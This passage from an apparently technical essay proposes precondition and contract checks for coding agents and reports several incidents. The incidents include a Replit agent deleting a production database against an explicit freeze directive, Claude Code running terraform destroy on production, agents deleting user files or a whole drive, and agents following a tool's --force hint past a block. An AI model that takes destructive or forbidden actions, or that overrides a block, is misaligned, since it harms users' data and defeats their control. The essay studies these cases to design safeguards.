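all(stamp(f) == v for (f, v) in plan.files)
```

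Agyemang and colleagues' server writes a handoff file with the task's status, the next steps and a hash for each listed file. When a new agent opens the handoff file, the server recomputes the hashes. A mismatch only produces a warning, so the new agent can continue with the old plan.

A harness could turn this warning into a guard by copying the recorded hashes into the new agent's read set. If schema.sql has changed since the old session, the harness would refuse the new agent's first write until the agent has read the current schema. This delays only agents whose plans are out of date. Anything derived from the files needs a similar guard against staleness. *StagedWorkspace* describes a system that keeps parsed copies of documents for searching. When files change, the system updates their parsed copies or marks them as stale before the next search.

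A plan can become outdated too. In what *Position* calls a stale correction, one agent announces a plan, another sends a correction, and a third starts work before the correction arrives. Every file may still match its stamp, so the harness also has to check that the plan is the latest version.

After a failure, an agent may rewrite the rest of its plan and continue. The danger is that the new version changes or repeats steps that have already taken effect. *Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows* (2026) proposes a contract for workflows that a model writes as code. It freezes the calls whose effects are already committed and lets the model append new ones. In terms of sets of steps, the condition is

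```
changed_steps ∩ committed_steps == ∅
```

A static check, which examines the code without running it, rejects a bad revision before it can trigger a paid action. One of the replay methods in the paper's comparison has no such check and assumes that the code hasn't changed.

### Four incidents from 2025 and 2026

Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, lost a folder of files while trying out Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* dates the incident to 21 July 2025. Gupta had asked the agent to move the contents of a folder into a new one. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) relays Gupta's own analysis of what followed:

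1. The agent ran a command to create the new folder. The command failed, and the agent didn't notice.
2. The agent moved the first file to the missing folder, so Windows renamed the file to the folder's name.
3. The agent moved the next file to the same place, which replaced the first one, and so on until only the last file was left.

A precondition of `is_directory(d)` would have blocked the first move. A check only that the target name was free would have let the first move rename its file but blocked the second, so no data would have been lost. Version stamps would not have helped, because nobody else was changing the files. Gupta pointed out that the agent never checked whether its command had worked. An instruction to check might have prevented the loss, but a move tool can perform the same test on every call.

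In the same month, an agent on the coding platform Replit wiped a production database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr. According to the AI Incident Database, this happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* quotes the agent's admission that it had violated a directive in the file replit.md, "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". According to WinBuzzer, Replit's chief executive said the deletion "should never be possible", and Lemkin eventually recovered the data.

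The rule was already in writing, and it was simple enough for a program to enforce:

```
not freeze_active or approved_by_user(change)
```

The approval has to come from the user through a channel that the agent can't write to. Prisma's command-line database tool, for example, used to respond to a blocked command by naming the option that overrides the block, such as `--force`. Prisma says agents tend to follow that advice because they are trying to get the command to succeed. It links this to a case in which a request about one field ended with 87 deleted tables, after a settings file had pointed the tool at the production database. Checking the database's identity against a list of test databases would also have refused that command.

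A more complicated loss happened on 26 February 2026 to Alexey Grigorev, who runs the DataTalks.Club course platform. Grigorev was using Claude Code with Terraform, which keeps a state file listing the servers and databases it manages. Grigorev (2026), in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, gives the sequence:

1. The state file was on an old computer. Without it, Terraform treated the existing systems as missing and began to create duplicates.
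2. Grigorev stopped this and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.
3. Grigorev copied over an archive from the old computer. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the production systems.
4. The agent ran `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything in the state file.

The command deleted the database, which held 2.5 years of coursework, and its automatic snapshots. Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it after 24 hours.

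Checks for stale files would probably have passed. The agent had just installed the state file itself, and nobody had changed it since. A rule that Terraform may use only the latest state wouldn't have helped either, because the command read whatever state was in place when it ran. What would have refused the command is a comparison of its effects with the request:

```
resources_to_destroy ⊆ duplicates
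```

A program could have compared the resources the agent had already reported as duplicates with the resources Terraform planned to destroy, which Terraform can list before destroying anything. The test would depend on the agent having identified the duplicates correctly, but the production database should not have been on the agent's list.

Grigorev afterwards turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and Amazon's settings. This is also a precondition, since the service blocks deletion of the database while the setting is on. Grigorev notes that anyone with command-line access can still turn the protection off, so it mainly stops accidents. Grigorev also stopped letting agents run any Terraform commands. Interviewed for Nolan's (2026) *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, Grigorev still recommended AI assistants but urged others to add safeguards.

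The last case is a first-hand report on the forum of Cursor, whose editor includes a coding agent. In *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, a user describes asking the agent to move a project from the C: drive to the D: drive. After moving it, the agent tried to remove the empty folder left behind, using a Windows command with options that delete a folder's contents without confirmation. Because the command contained nested quotation marks, Windows interpreted the path as the root of the C: drive. The command deleted about 200 GB of data.

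A guard that inspected the text of the command might well have accepted it, since the error arose when the shell interpreted the quotes. A delete tool that passes the path directly to the operating system avoids that step. There was also a simpler remedy. Without the extra options, the Windows command `rmdir` removes a folder only if

```
is_empty(folder)
```

The agent assumed the folder was empty, so it didn't need the version of the command that also deletes a folder's contents. The plain version would have failed on the C: drive without deleting it.

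A delete tool that has to remove full folders should first follow any links to where they lead, then check that every file is inside the permitted folder. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, mentions a Claude Code session in September 2026 that deleted about 48,000 project files, despite an instruction to change only a test copy. Cross attributes the loss to a Windows junction, a folder entry that leads to another folder.

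### Failures beyond any precondition

An edit can pass every check in the table and still be wrong. Suppose an agent has to make migrate.py skip customers without an email address but gets the condition backwards, so the script skips customers who have one. The agent has read the current files, the replaced line occurs once, and the change is within the contract. A test with one customer of each kind would catch the mistake, and a harness could require that test to pass before the commit. But somebody has to think of the test, and the edit may go wrong in a way that no test covers.

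Mistakes of this sort seem to be common. Nolan reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied AI solutions that had passed a well-known coding benchmark and found that human reviewers would have rejected half of them for inadequate quality. The study dates from early 2026 or before, and models have improved since, so the share may now be lower. Liu and colleagues examined failed runs of STORM, which checks every file an agent has read, and found that most failing tests involved wrong results, missing functions or mismatched types. The agents had based their code on current files, but a lot of it didn't work as intended.

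Automatic checks on the result can also be too weak to catch an error. In three runs of Chen and colleagues' tests of their edit contracts, an agent miswrote a citation command. The contract allowed the edit and the document compiled. Only the researchers' exact test of the finished text revealed the error.

A precondition cannot separate a mistaken goal from an intended one, because it depends only on the write and the state of the files. Suppose two people with identical repositories both ask an agent to cut customers' names at 50 characters, but one of them meant to type 80. The agent produces the same write in both cases, so any precondition that refuses the mistaken edit must also refuse the intended one.

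A contract adds the user's limits to the inputs, but it takes them from the request, so it contains the same mistake. The only way to tell the two cases apart is to get more information, for example by asking the person to confirm the number. Even that can fail. Before the Terraform loss, Claude had advised Grigorev to keep the new website separate from the course platform, but Grigorev told it to combine them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. A guard that enforced the user's decision would have enforced this one, which exposed the production database to the later mistake.

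Two edits can also be compatible as text but clash in meaning. Suppose agent A writes a migration that stores times in UTC in the created_at column of schema.sql. After A finishes, agent B reads all the current files and adds report.py, which treats those times as local. The report is wrong by several hours for most users. The run is serializable because the agents worked one after the other, and Git merges the changes without a conflict because the agents wrote to different files. Tests on a server set to UTC would also pass.

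*Position* similarly points out that when a system automatically brings separate copies of data into agreement, the copies can end up identical and still break a rule that the application depends on. Liu and colleagues give two examples from programming: agents that write the same helper function with different parameters, and agents that make incompatible assumptions about a shared data structure. STORM's comments about each agent's purpose help only if an agent writes down the assumption that matters and the next agent acts on it.

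A team that discovers such a clash can often make the missing rule testable. It could rename the column to created_at_utc and add a test that runs the report in another time zone. A harness that runs this test before each commit would block the next edit that mixes up the two times, but not one that mixes up currencies in a similar way.
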